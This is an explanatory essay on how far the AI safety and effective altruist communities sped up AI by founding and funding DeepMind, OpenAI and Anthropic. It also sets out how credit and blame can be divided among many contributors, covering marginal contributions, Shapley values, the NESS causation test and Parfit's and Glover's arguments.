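# Who Sped Up AI and Who Made It Safer: Dividing Credit and Blame Among Many Contributors

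## Who is accused of speeding up AI, and why is the charge hard to settle?

The AI safety community consists of the people and organisations whose stated motive is to reduce the risk that AI causes a catastrophe, including human extinction. It overlaps heavily with the effective altruist and rationalist movements. Effective altruists use evidence and estimates to try to work out where money or effort does the most good, and many of them rank AI among the top causes. Rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a discussion site that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky set up around 2009, where they debated how to reason well and how machines smarter than people might behave.

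The charge against this community is that people who feared advanced AI helped found, fund and staff the companies that built it, and so brought the danger closer. Chipmakers, large technology companies, investors and academic researchers also contributed to the speed-up, and the dispute is about how much of it to attribute to the people who were worried.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres argued in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that no group had done more than the "doomers" to accelerate the AI race, and that there would probably be no race without them. Some of the accused partly agree. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace ran an office in Berkeley for effective altruists and rationalists, and explained its closure in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). They thought the community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and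 had probably made AI arrive considerably sooner than it otherwise would have. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the passage in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* and agreed that the community had this influence but did not regret it. In July 2026 Elon Musk said he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's dominance and had ended up speeding up the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*.

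The agreement among such different people is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely on the same few episodes between 2010 and 2021, Cowen was commenting on Habryka and Pace, and none of them measured anything. Musk also owns a competitor of OpenAI and had just lost a lawsuit against it.

### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A person's timeline is the date by which they expect AGI or a similar milestone, so "short timelines" means expecting it soon. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In July 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (which owns DeepMind) and Musk's xAI had all released new models within the month.

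Acceleration is how much earlier a milestone arrives because of an action. If AGI arrives in 2030 but would have arrived in 2032 had a certain company never existed, that company accelerated AGI by two years. A laboratory that opens five years early brings AGI forward by less than five years if later entrants, with cheaper and faster chips, would have made up most of the lost time. People who judge acceleration by when work began will therefore tend to give larger figures than people who judge it by when the milestone arrives.

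The community itself worried about this. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, lists "acceleration risk" among the terms that the community's members spread through the industry in the early 2020s. The term refers to the risk of setting off a competition between companies or countries that shortens timelines.

### How the three companies began

**DeepMind.** In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, was looking for money to build AGI with two colleagues, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Yudkowsky introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel, who became the company's first major backer, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs. The introduction took place at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on advanced AI that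 Yudkowsky had co-founded with Thiel and the engineer Ray Kurzweil. Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis did not mention his company at first, caught Thiel's interest with a remark about bishops and knights, and made his pitch at Thiel's house the next day. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced of the danger, invested in 2011. Musk invested later, after Hassabis pointed out that hostile machines could pursue people to Mars.

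Hassabis might have found a rich backer even without the introduction, since he was determined enough to 
prepare for the meeting for a year, as he told Metz and colleagues. Mallaby thinks he would not have, because nobody else would have invested in a company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. If Mallaby is right, DeepMind owed its start in 2010 to a network that Yudkowsky had helped to build. Even so, someone else might soon have pursued AGI research if DeepMind had not.

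**OpenAI.** Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with extreme risks from technology. On 2–5 January 2015, it brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in Puerto Rico to find research directions that would keep the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls, according to the institute's *AI Conference* (2015). Musk and all three founders of DeepMind attended, according to the LessWrong notice *Slides online from The Future of AI*. That July, Musk quarrelled with Larry Page, then head of Google, over whether AI would destroy humanity. A few weeks later, Musk had dinner with several researchers and Sam Altman, who ran a start-up incubator. That dinner led to the founding of OpenAI before the year ended.

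The Puerto Rico conference is the weakest link in this chain, because Musk's fear of AI and his interest in it were older. He had invested in DeepMind years earlier and had tried to buy the whole company before Google did. Pride and rivalry were involved as well as fear. Metz and colleagues trace OpenAI to the quarrel with Page and to Musk's anger at losing DeepMind. Mallaby's biography, quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, adds a grievance from DeepMind's side. It says Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman sat in on a DeepMind safety board meeting in the summer of 2015, listened to the company's plans, and then used them "to double-cross" Hassabis.

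**Anthropic.** The community's role is plainest here. Dario Amodei, a researcher with ties to effective altruism, led the work at OpenAI on GPT-3, a text-generating program trained on enormous quantities of writing. He thought the company's 2019 deal with Microsoft was too commercial. He and others asked the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. *Gods and Demons* attributes the break to a deeper disagreement about how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilisation, which made Altman's lack of candour look dangerous as well as unpleasant. The group started Anthropic in 2021. Metz and colleagues count about 15 engineers and scientists in the group, while the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* counts seven founders. Tallinn led the first large round of investment. Members of the community founded the company, funded it and filled many of its early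 posts. It remains unclear how much the company's existence has affected the date of AGI.

### Were the fear and the ambition separate?

Defenders of the community answer that worry about AI and the wish to build it had different origins. Their strongest example is Hassabis, who "was never part of the Singularity crowd", according to Mallaby's biography. Mallaby describes a teenager already obsessed with AI, who turned down a very large cheque from a video-game company to study computer science at Cambridge. He left the university in 1997, long before LessWrong existed.

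Other parts of the history have even less to do with safety. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto showed that a neural network, a program that learns from examples, could recognise everyday objects with surprising accuracy. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind then bid in an auction to hire the three. DeepMind, the only bidder whose founding had ties to people worried about AI safety, dropped out early, and the price still reached $44 million.

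*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a world in which Yudkowsky never spoke to Hassabis, Altman or the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Language models still arrive. The public learns about them in 2025, when they take over back offices without years of hype, and nobody discusses catastrophe. The essay rightly warns against building "castles of reasoning on fictional evidence", because an invented history proves nothing about the real one. But every estimate of acceleration relies on an invented history, including the estimates of six months to more than a decade that readers traded under Habryka and Pace's post.

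The reply is stronger for the field as a whole than for DeepMind. Even if DeepMind's founders came to their ambition on their own, they may still have needed someone else to introduce them to a financier. And Legg's wish to build AGI was never separate from his worry about its dangers. Torres notes in Salon that Legg wrote on a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in 2001, whose listed subjects included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when AI begins to redesign itself. In 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, Legg called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" on LessWrong.

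### Who belongs to the community?

Any answer to the charge depends on whom it covers, and the people who matter most are the hardest to place.

Of DeepMind's founders, Legg has the strongest claim to be a member of the community, because he took part in its discussions for years. Hassabis took the risk seriously and made an independent oversight board a condition of the sale to Google, but he came to the subject independently. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He reportedly once embraced effective altruism, but *Gods and Demons* describes people on both sides of the argument as unsure where his loyalties lay. Musk has called AI the biggest existential threat. In 2023 he signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and four months later he announced xAI. John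 Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. It is unclear whether his earlier years at OpenAI should also be attributed to the community.

Thiel's case shows why money is a poor test. He financed both Yudkowsky and DeepMind, yet Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reported that he said in a recent lecture that this century's Antichrist would be "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Signatures are a poor test too. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the Puerto Rico conference, also published an open letter against autonomous weapons. According to its *2015 A Year in Review*, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed the letter, including Yann LeCun of Facebook, who later became one of the best-known critics of extinction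 fears.

Stated motive is a better test, though an imperfect one. People may be insincere about their motives, and the test does not distinguish those who want to slow AI down from those who want to build it first. Hao attributes to Amodei the view that developers should accelerate AI while holding back its adoption. If that is right, part of the acceleration was a strategy, and it is inaccurate to describe that part as worried people defeating their own purpose.

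Dates also make the charge hard to settle. Effective altruists took that name around 2011, after DeepMind had opened, and some of them decline responsibility for anything earlier. But effective altruists also like to claim GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky founded in 2007. If they take credit for earlier successes, they can hardly disown Yudkowsky's conference because of its date.

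| Who counts | DeepMind, 2010 | OpenAI, 2015 | Anthropic, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists, from about 2011 | No part in the founding | Some early researchers, such as Amodei | Founders, investors and many early staff |
| Rationalists too, with their earlier work | Yudkowsky's introduction, Legg as co-founder, Tallinn's investment | The same researchers, and the influence of rationalist writing | Little change |
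| Anyone who has publicly called AI a threat to humanity | The founders themselves, and Musk's money | Musk and Altman, and so the founding itself | Little change |

The charge against Anthropic's founders barely changes from row to row. The charge over OpenAI changes a great deal, mostly depending on whether Musk and Altman are counted. The widest definition makes the accusation almost true by definition because, as Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations, "every single one of the early AI labs" began with people saying they must not destroy humanity. That definition also includes rivals who sued one another in "the community", so it is hard to say what they could have decided together.

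Members run into the same problem among themselves. In the discussion under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, one reader said that people disagreed about how much of "the field" did useful work because they had different groups in mind. The reader's example was whether the field included the people at Anthropic who make its models more capable, or only the effective altruists among them. When a reader suggested simply filtering who came in, a member of the team behind the office replied that "we do not get to unilaterally decide who is part of the community".

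### Cause, blame and what to do next

Even when it is settled who belongs to the group, people tend to confuse three questions. One is the causal question of how much later AGI would arrive if these people had acted differently. The answer is a length of time and involves no praise or blame.

Blame depends not only on how much someone sped up AI, but also on what they could have foreseen, what they intended and what else they could have done. Musk says he never anticipated the effects of founding OpenAI. If true, that affects how harshly to judge him, but not how much he sped up AI. Someone who starts a reckless laboratory that fails within a year may deserve plenty of blame even if the laboratory never sped up AI.

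What to do next is a separate question. Torres concludes from the history that governments should stop listening to rationalists and effective altruists, which assumes that people whose plans went wrong are poor guides now. Their record may well show bad judgement, but some of them also know the companies from the inside. Habryka and Pace drew a different lesson from a similar history and closed their office. By early 2025 their team was running another venue, Lighthaven, and one of them explained that they had come to regret which people and projects they had invested in, but still thought it worthwhile to bring people together in person. Musk now wants rival companies to have a week or two to examine each other's models before release, and the merits of that proposal don't depend on his having funded OpenAI.

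## How can one result be divided among many contributors?

Torres claims that there would probably be no AI race without the "doomers", which means imagining history without a whole group of people. Mallaby claims that nobody else would have invested in DeepMind, which means imagining history without one investor. Both could be right, and so could someone who thinks there would be no race without fast chips. But we can't simply add up the delays these claims imply, because each claim is about a different imaginary history.

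Suppose three companies affect when AGI arrives: a chipmaker (C), a laboratory with ties to the safety community (L), and a big technology company with its own laboratory (B). Without any of them, AGI would arrive in January 2032. With all three, it arrives in January 2031, so together they bring it forward by 12 months.

### Removing one company or several

A company's marginal contribution is the outcome with that company minus the outcome without it, allowing for how everyone else would have reacted to its absence. Effective altruists usually call this counterfactual impact. If removing any one of the three companies would eliminate the whole 12 months of acceleration, each has a marginal contribution of 12 months. These contributions add up to 36 months, three times the actual acceleration.

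Now suppose that the work needs C and only one of the two laboratories. C's marginal contribution is still 12 months, because neither laboratory can do anything without chips. But L and B each have a marginal contribution of zero, because if either disappeared, the other would do the work just as quickly. This is called overdetermination, which means that several causes were each enough, so removing one changes little or nothing.

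A group counterfactual is the same difference when a whole set of companies is removed together. Without both L and B, AGI arrives 12 months later, but removing either one alone causes no delay. The safety community's contribution therefore depends on who belongs to it, which is disputed. If the community includes L's founders but not B's, its contribution is zero. If fear of AI also motivated B's founders, and the definition is broad enough to include people like Musk and Altman, its contribution is the full 12 months. Removing the companies one at a time and adding up the delays would give zero under either definition.

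Many real disputes lie between these extremes, because a rival would have done the same work later or less well. Suppose C and B alone would bring AGI forward by 8 months, C and L alone by 12 months, and all three together also by 12 months. L's marginal contribution is then 4 months and B's is zero.

The words "reacting as they would" are easy to forget, and ignoring them can make L's figure too large or too small. If B shelved its own project because L was ahead, a historian who removes L but leaves B's project on the shelf will conclude that L brought AGI forward by 12 months, when B would have gone back to work and made up 8 of them. If B instead invested partly because of L's early results, then without L it would have invested less, and a historian who holds B's spending fixed will underestimate L's effect.

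### Averaging over every order

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a way of dividing a joint result so that the shares add up to the total. Imagine that the players join one at a time in a random order. Each gets whatever the total rises by at the moment of joining. A player's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over every possible order. For the example in which B is the slower laboratory, the six orders give these figures in months:

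| Order of joining | C adds | L adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, L, B | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| C, B, L | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| L, C, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| L, B, C | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, L | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| B, L, C | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 7.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, slides for a course on game theory, give a formula that amounts to the following:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

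n is the number of players, S is any group that does not include player i, |S| is the number of players in S, and v(S) is the result S would achieve alone. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds by joining them. The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 6. The sum covers every possible S. In the example, L adds 12 months when only C has come before it, which happens in one of the six orders, and 4 months when both C and B have, which happens in two. L's Shapley value is therefore 12 × 1/6 + 4 × 2/6, or about 3.3 months.

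In the version of the example where all three companies are necessary, only the last to join adds anything. Each company comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 4 months. In the version where either laboratory is enough alongside C, C adds 12 months unless it comes first, so it gets an average of 8. L adds 12 months only in the order C, L, B, which is one of the six possible orders, so it gets 2. B also gets 2, by the same reasoning.

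| Situation | Marginal contributions of C, L and B | Their sum | Loss if L and B both disappear | Shapley values of C, L and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are necessary | 12, 12, 12 | 36 | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |
| C and either laboratory are enough | 12, 0, 0 | 12 | 12 | 8, 2, 2 |
| B is slower than L | 12, 4, 0 | 16 | 12 | 7.3, 3.3, 1.3 |

Shapley analyzed a market with the same structure as the version in which either laboratory is enough. One trader has a left glove, two others have a right glove each, and a matching pair is worth a dollar. His method gives the owner of the left glove about 67 cents and the others about 17 cents each, the same proportions as 8, 2 and 2. Under pure competition the right gloves would be worth nothing, because there is one too many. Shapley thought his method gave the right gloves' owners some credit for their bargaining power.

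But bargaining is a poor description of how AI developed. Shapley assumed that players measure their gains on one scale and can transfer them as freely as money, but L cannot give C a month of acceleration. Anyone who uses his method to write history therefore needs a reason other than bargaining to trust it.

The usual reason for using the Shapley value is that it follows from four conditions that many people find fair. The shares add up to the total (efficiency). Players who would add the same amount to every group get the same share (symmetry). A player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing (the null or dummy player condition). If the same players produce two separate results, each player's share of the two together is the sum of their separate shares (additivity). Jackson and colleagues state that only the Shapley value meets all four conditions. This is a theorem, but people can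 accept it and still reject the conditions.

### The dispute among philanthropists

Effective altruists have argued about these measures mainly because charities and donors want to know how much good they have done. In *Shapley values* (2019), Nuño Sempere urged effective altruists to use Shapley values instead of marginal contributions, partly because marginal contributions can add up to more or less than the total. For example, Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so each has a marginal contribution of zero and neither gets any credit. Sempere also imagined ten people who each release a copy of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, when the first copy does all the harm. Each person's marginal harm is zero, because the other nine would have released it anyway, but each person's Shapley value is a tenth of the harm.

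Sempere also worried about incentives. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that does 10. Each can claim a marginal contribution of 15 for the joint project but only 10 for a separate one, even though the two separate projects do 20 units of good in total. Donors who want the largest claim will prefer the worse outcome. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so donors who try to maximise their Shapley values will make the better choice.

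In one real case, a donor told GiveWell, the charity evaluator, about a plan to give a charity $1 million. GiveWell thought the charity should receive about $6 million in all. If GiveWell allowed for the gift, it would steer $1 million less to the charity, which would end up with $6 million. If the donor kept quiet until everyone else had paid, the charity would get $7 million. Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, recommended that the two sides split equally what they gained by cooperating, beyond what each could have achieved alone.

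Defenders of marginal contributions reply that the double counting comes from adding the contributions together. AGI would arrive 12 months later without C, and also 12 months later without all three companies. Both figures are correct, but their 36-month total doesn't measure any effect the companies had, separately or together. Similarly, if someone pulls a drowning child out of a pond, calls an ambulance and gives first aid, each act may have been necessary, but together they saved one child, not three.

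This reply is logically right, but organisations publish their claims separately, and readers mistakenly add them up. Readers can make the same mistake with estimates of how much DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up AI.

The argument over incentives is harder to settle. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Sempere quotes, pointed out that if Bob has already paid his half of the joint project, Alice can do 15 units of good by completing it or 10 by going elsewhere, yet a simple Shapley calculation favours the 10. Ord suggested treating settled choices as fixed and sharing credit only among people who are still deciding. Sempere objected that Bob could exploit this by committing early to a favourite cause to draw in Alice's money. That objection matters among donors who deal with each other every year, but much less when assigning credit for past events, since no accounting rule adopted now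 can change what Thiel did in 2010.

### Who counts as a player?

L's Shapley value depends on how the other companies are divided into players, but its marginal contribution does not. In the version where all three companies are necessary, C could be counted as two firms, one that designs the chips and one that makes them. Each of the four necessary players would then get 3 months. L's share would fall from 4 months to 3, and the chip business's total would rise from 4 to 6, though nothing about the chips or the laboratories had changed.

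Combining players can raise their share too. When either laboratory is enough, L and B get 2 months each, or 4 together. If one company owned both, that company and C would each be necessary, and the laboratories would get 6. Adding rivals lowers the laboratories' share. With a third laboratory as good as L and B, C gets 9 months and each laboratory gets 1. Sempere does the same calculation for a job with three equally good applicants who have nothing else to do. If the work is worth 100 units, the employer gets 75 and each applicant about 8.

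He found that the grouping also changes a charity's apparent cost-effectiveness. In his made-up example, an Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity raises that to 35% by spending $100,000 on reminders. If the government counts as one player, the charity has spent 40 cents for each vaccination credited to it. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the figure is $2.20. The charity is still more cost-effective than the government, but by a much smaller margin.

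It is also unclear what should count as a player. A historian might treat chips as part of the background, like electricity. If so, and if either laboratory is enough, L and B share the 12 months equally, so L gets 6 instead of 2, though its marginal contribution is still zero.

Sempere came to see the choice of players as one of several problems that no rule could entirely avoid. He listed four more properties that he would like a rule to have:

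- A group's share should equal the sum of its members' shares, so that nobody gains by forming a "cabal" or breaking one up.
- Someone who does most of the work should get more than a "parasite" who does very little of it.
- The rule should work without anyone having to decide what counts as an agent. Sempere wanted one that did not need to distinguish between Newton and the apple.
- Someone who wastes money on a hopeless project should not get credit if a stranger happens to rescue it.

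The Shapley value has none of these extra properties. Since it is the only rule that meets the original four conditions, no rule can meet those conditions and also have the extra properties. Sempere called this an impossibility theorem, though he thought it obvious and probably not original, and compared it with the trade-offs between voting systems. Two of the extra properties are too vague to be mathematical, but the one about cabals is precise and is enough by itself to create the conflict.

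The problem of effort bears on the founding of DeepMind. In Sempere's illustration, Peter hears about a good project and calls Anna, who provides all the money and labour. The project wouldn't exist without the call, so each gets half the credit. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and Thiel supplied the money. If the introduction and the money were both necessary, Yudkowsky and Thiel have equal Shapley values, however little time the introduction took. Some people will find that absurd, while others will think a rare introduction deserves as much credit as the money.

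Shapley offers a partial solution to the grouping problem. In a model of small farmers who pool their land and labour, he found that when every player is small compared with the whole, splitting them further hardly changes the result. One could in principle divide the AI industry into individual dollars and hours of work, but the dispute is about a few large companies and a handful of founders, so the grouping will usually matter.

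### Redundant work and unearned credit

Suppose a donor has $5,000 to give. One project would save three lives, but another donor is 99.9% certain to pay for it, and it would then have no use for more money. A second project would save one life and has no other funder. A simple Shapley calculation credits the donor with 1.5 lives for joining the first project, half of the three saved, and with one life for funding the second. Yet the donor's money would save only 0.003 lives on average at the first project.

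The same difficulty came up in a debate over vaccines. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* considers three teams that each have an independent 50% chance of developing one. Each team's marginal contribution is its chance of being the only one to succeed, which is 12.5%. The three contributions add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%, so marginal contributions seem to undervalue the effort as a whole. Each team's Shapley value is a third of the 87.5%, or about 29%.

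One reader answered with an example in which a vaccine is worth 8 units and each attempt to make it costs 2. After costs, the expected value is 2 units with either one or two attempts, but only 1 unit with three. With three teams, each team's Shapley value is a third of a unit. Because that is above zero, teams that relied on it would all go ahead, even though the third attempt costs 2 units and adds only 1 on average. Another reader pointed out that the teams should compare the project with other uses of their money, which would help unless the next best use was worth nothing. The essay calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for thinking about cooperation, but its author conceded to a critic in the discussion that it was the wrong tool.

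Some of the apparent failures disappear when the inputs are chosen carefully. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined four people who can save a hundred lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead save fifty other lives alone. If she counts an equal share of the joint rescue, she gets 25 for joining and 50 for acting alone, so she acts alone and the hundred die. Sempere replies that a proper Shapley calculation includes what she can do alone. She then gets 62.5 for joining and 50 for acting alone, so she joins.

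Another objection is that both measures can credit people who deserve none. If a bus driver goes off a cliff, and Superman catches the bus and sets it down at its destination ahead of schedule, the driver's Shapley value is half of the time saved, because the early arrival needed both of them. The driver's marginal contribution is all of the time saved, because without the fall Superman would not have come and the bus would have arrived on time. The problem is therefore worse for marginal contributions, although the objection is sometimes raised against Shapley values in particular. The safety community could likewise get undeserved credit if a laboratory it founded caused a scare that led governments to regulate AI.

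### The histories that nobody observed

In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Nicolas Côté and Bastian Steuwer (2022) raise a more practical problem with benefits that arrive all at once after many people have contributed. They describe a farmer who cannot move a lump of rock alone but can move it with her wife. A Shapley calculation requires knowing what groups that never formed would have achieved, which is easy in this case because everyone knows that it takes two people. The Shapley value is much less useful to a charity that wants to end female genital mutilation or child marriage. The custom may collapse once enough families abandon it, but nobody knows in advance how many that is.

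AI is more like the custom than the rock. To estimate L's marginal contribution, a historian has to imagine one date, when AGI would have arrived without L. A Shapley value for three players requires a date for each of eight combinations, including the one with nobody in it. Only the combination with all three players actually happened, so the historian has to invent the other seven dates. With ten players, the historian has to invent 1,023. Some of these histories hardly make sense, such as one with DeepMind but no computer chips, Google or university research.

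Shapley values are therefore less precise than they look. They always add up to the total, even when most of the numbers behind them are guesses. A marginal contribution rests on only one guess, which readers can see and dispute.

### A decision, a prize and a historical judgement

Someone deciding whether to join a frontier lab should use their marginal contribution, which is how the world would differ if someone else took the job or the post stayed empty. This includes how the lab and its rivals would react. The share of credit the new employee would split with chipmakers is irrelevant to this decision. If a hundred safety researchers are deciding together whether to leave, they should use the group counterfactual, because each may be replaceable even if the whole group is not.

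A prize is different because the contributors have to share the money. *Shapley values an introductory example* describes three players whose marginal contributions add up to 500, which is more than they produce together, so there isn't enough to pay each player a full marginal contribution. Shapley values add up to exactly what the players produce. But the people who award a prize may also care about effort, luck and intentions, which the formula leaves out. Sempere himself warned that Shapley values were imperfect for rewarding and punishing people.

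The group counterfactual is usually the best place to start a historical judgement, provided that the historian says exactly who is in the group and what everyone else would have done. The historian can then use the marginal contributions of single companies to tell whether the group's effect came from one of them or from several that could have replaced each other. Shapley values are more useful when there are few factors and researchers can estimate the effect of changing each one, such as when dividing progress in language models between computing power and better methods. A Shapley value for a company or social movement means little unless the list of players is stated, and it is worth trying more than one list.

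The choice of measure also affects which replies to Torres are relevant. He makes a group counterfactual claim, that the race would not have happened without the safety community. Evidence that Google would have built the same systems a few months later counts against this claim. It isn't weakened if the safety community was only one of twenty necessary contributors, because removing any one of them would still have prevented the race. Whether the people involved deserve less blame because someone else would have done the same is a moral question that can't be settled by any of the three measures.

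## Does it excuse a contributor that others would have done the same?

Two assassins shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither assassin made a difference to whether the man died, because the other would have killed him anyway. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, thought it absurd to conclude that neither had acted wrongly.

Researchers who have made AI more powerful sometimes make the same excuse. They say a rival was about to do the same, so the world is no worse off. If that excuse is sound, we need to know why it doesn't also clear the assassins.

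### Causes that were not needed

Lawyers ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that this test fails when something else would have been enough to cause the harm. Richard Wright proposed a replacement in 1985, building on work by H.L.A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J.L. Mackie (*The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*). He defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions, which gives the NESS test its name.

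Applying the test to the first assassin means listing conditions that were together enough to kill the man, such as the first bullet, its path and the absence of armour, while leaving out the second bullet. Without the first bullet, the other conditions on the list are no longer enough, so the first bullet is a cause. The second bullet is a cause for the same reason. Similarly, if someone wins an election by 11 votes to 0, any six of those votes would have been enough, so each of the eleven is a cause of the victory, although no single voter could have prevented it.

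The test is meant to exclude causes that never took effect. As Neyers (2004) explains in *Loss of a Chance et al*, if someone poisons a man and another person shoots him dead before the poison works, the poisoner did not cause the death. This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces the effect before another can. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, call Wright's account the most influential in its field but criticise it mainly over pre-emption. A fatal dose also looks sufficient for death, so the test needs a reason to exclude the poison that doesn't already assume the poison was not the cause. Even so, Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly do.

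Wright and Puppe describe a "no worse off" limit on liability, under which someone who caused an injury may avoid liability if it would almost certainly have happened anyway from a cause nobody was responsible for. The limit might protect someone who carelessly burned down a house an hour before a flood reached it, but probably not an AI company whose rival would have built the same dangerous system, because the rival would have been responsible too.

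### How close each contributor was to being decisive

The NESS test gives only a yes or a no. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed a scale. A contributor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that contributor. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. For the assassins, k is 1, so each has a degree of 1/2.

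These figures are not shares of a total. The six winning voters in the 6–5 election each have a degree of 1, which adds up to 6. The figures also don't reflect the size of each contribution. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers two people who support the same candidate, one with 1,000 votes and the other with a single vote. If the first person can split the 1,000 votes evenly between the candidates, that one change would make the second person's vote decisive, so the second person has a degree of 1/2. By this measure, a tiny research group could look half as responsible as a technology giant.

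A contributor's degree of responsibility also depends on which imaginary histories we allow. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2 and Billy 0, on the assumption that Billy never misses. If we allow a history in which Billy throws and misses, Suzy's degree rises to 1. A laboratory's degree of responsibility would likewise depend on whether we allow a history in which its rival fails.

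### What people do together

Parfit wanted to keep the idea that an act harms someone only if that person would otherwise have been better off. On this definition, neither assassin harms the victim, because the other would have killed him anyway. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The assassins' acts together harm the victim, since he would have lived if neither had acted.

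But the victim would also have lived if both assassins and the dancer Fred Astaire had acted differently, and Astaire had nothing to do with the killing. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

Parfit tested this rule on two poisonings. In both, X tricks someone into drinking a poison that kills painfully within minutes, and Y kills the victim painlessly before the poison takes effect. In one version, Y would have killed the victim anyway, so X and Y are both in the group. In the other, Y acts only because the victim is already dying, and does so to save someone else's life. X could then have prevented the death without Y's help, so Parfit holds X alone responsible.

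The excuse that a rival would have done the same work holds only if the rival would have existed anyway. This matters for AI because companies often respond to each other. OpenAI was founded partly because Musk was angry at losing DeepMind, so DeepMind's founders could hardly excuse themselves by pointing out that OpenAI would have done the work.

Parfit's rule has trouble with the earlier example in which a chipmaker and either of two laboratories are enough to speed up AI. The chipmaker could have prevented the acceleration by itself, so it counts as the smallest group, and the rule leaves out both laboratories. Parfit noticed a related difficulty in a case where five people stand on a platform to lift trapped miners and four would be enough. Any two of them could have prevented the rescue by leaving, so there is no single smallest group. Counting every group that has no unnecessary members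 would instead include the laboratories, and would give much the same list of causes as the NESS test.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

*Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 essay by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says that someone else would take the job if he didn't. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same. Yet he doesn't think that asking "What if everyone did that?" refutes the scientist. A full description of the choice includes the fact that someone equally able would otherwise take the job, and with that fact included, asking about everyone usually gives the same answer as asking about the scientist alone.

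Glover relied more on side effects. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, which the next candidate might not have done. Refusing on principle might slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and would let the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job and deliberately working slowly would require constant deception, which is hard to confine to one part of life. But Glover conceded that side effects sometimes favour taking the job, for example if the scientist has little influence, a large family and no other offers.

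In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) applied similar reasoning to careers. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would save nine, her taking the job saves only one extra life a week. If she works for an oil company instead, whoever would otherwise have had that job would probably have caused at least as much pollution, and she can give away much of her salary. MacAskill ruled out jobs such as contract killing. His main example was Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than someone else would have, and used the money he made to save 1,200 Jews.

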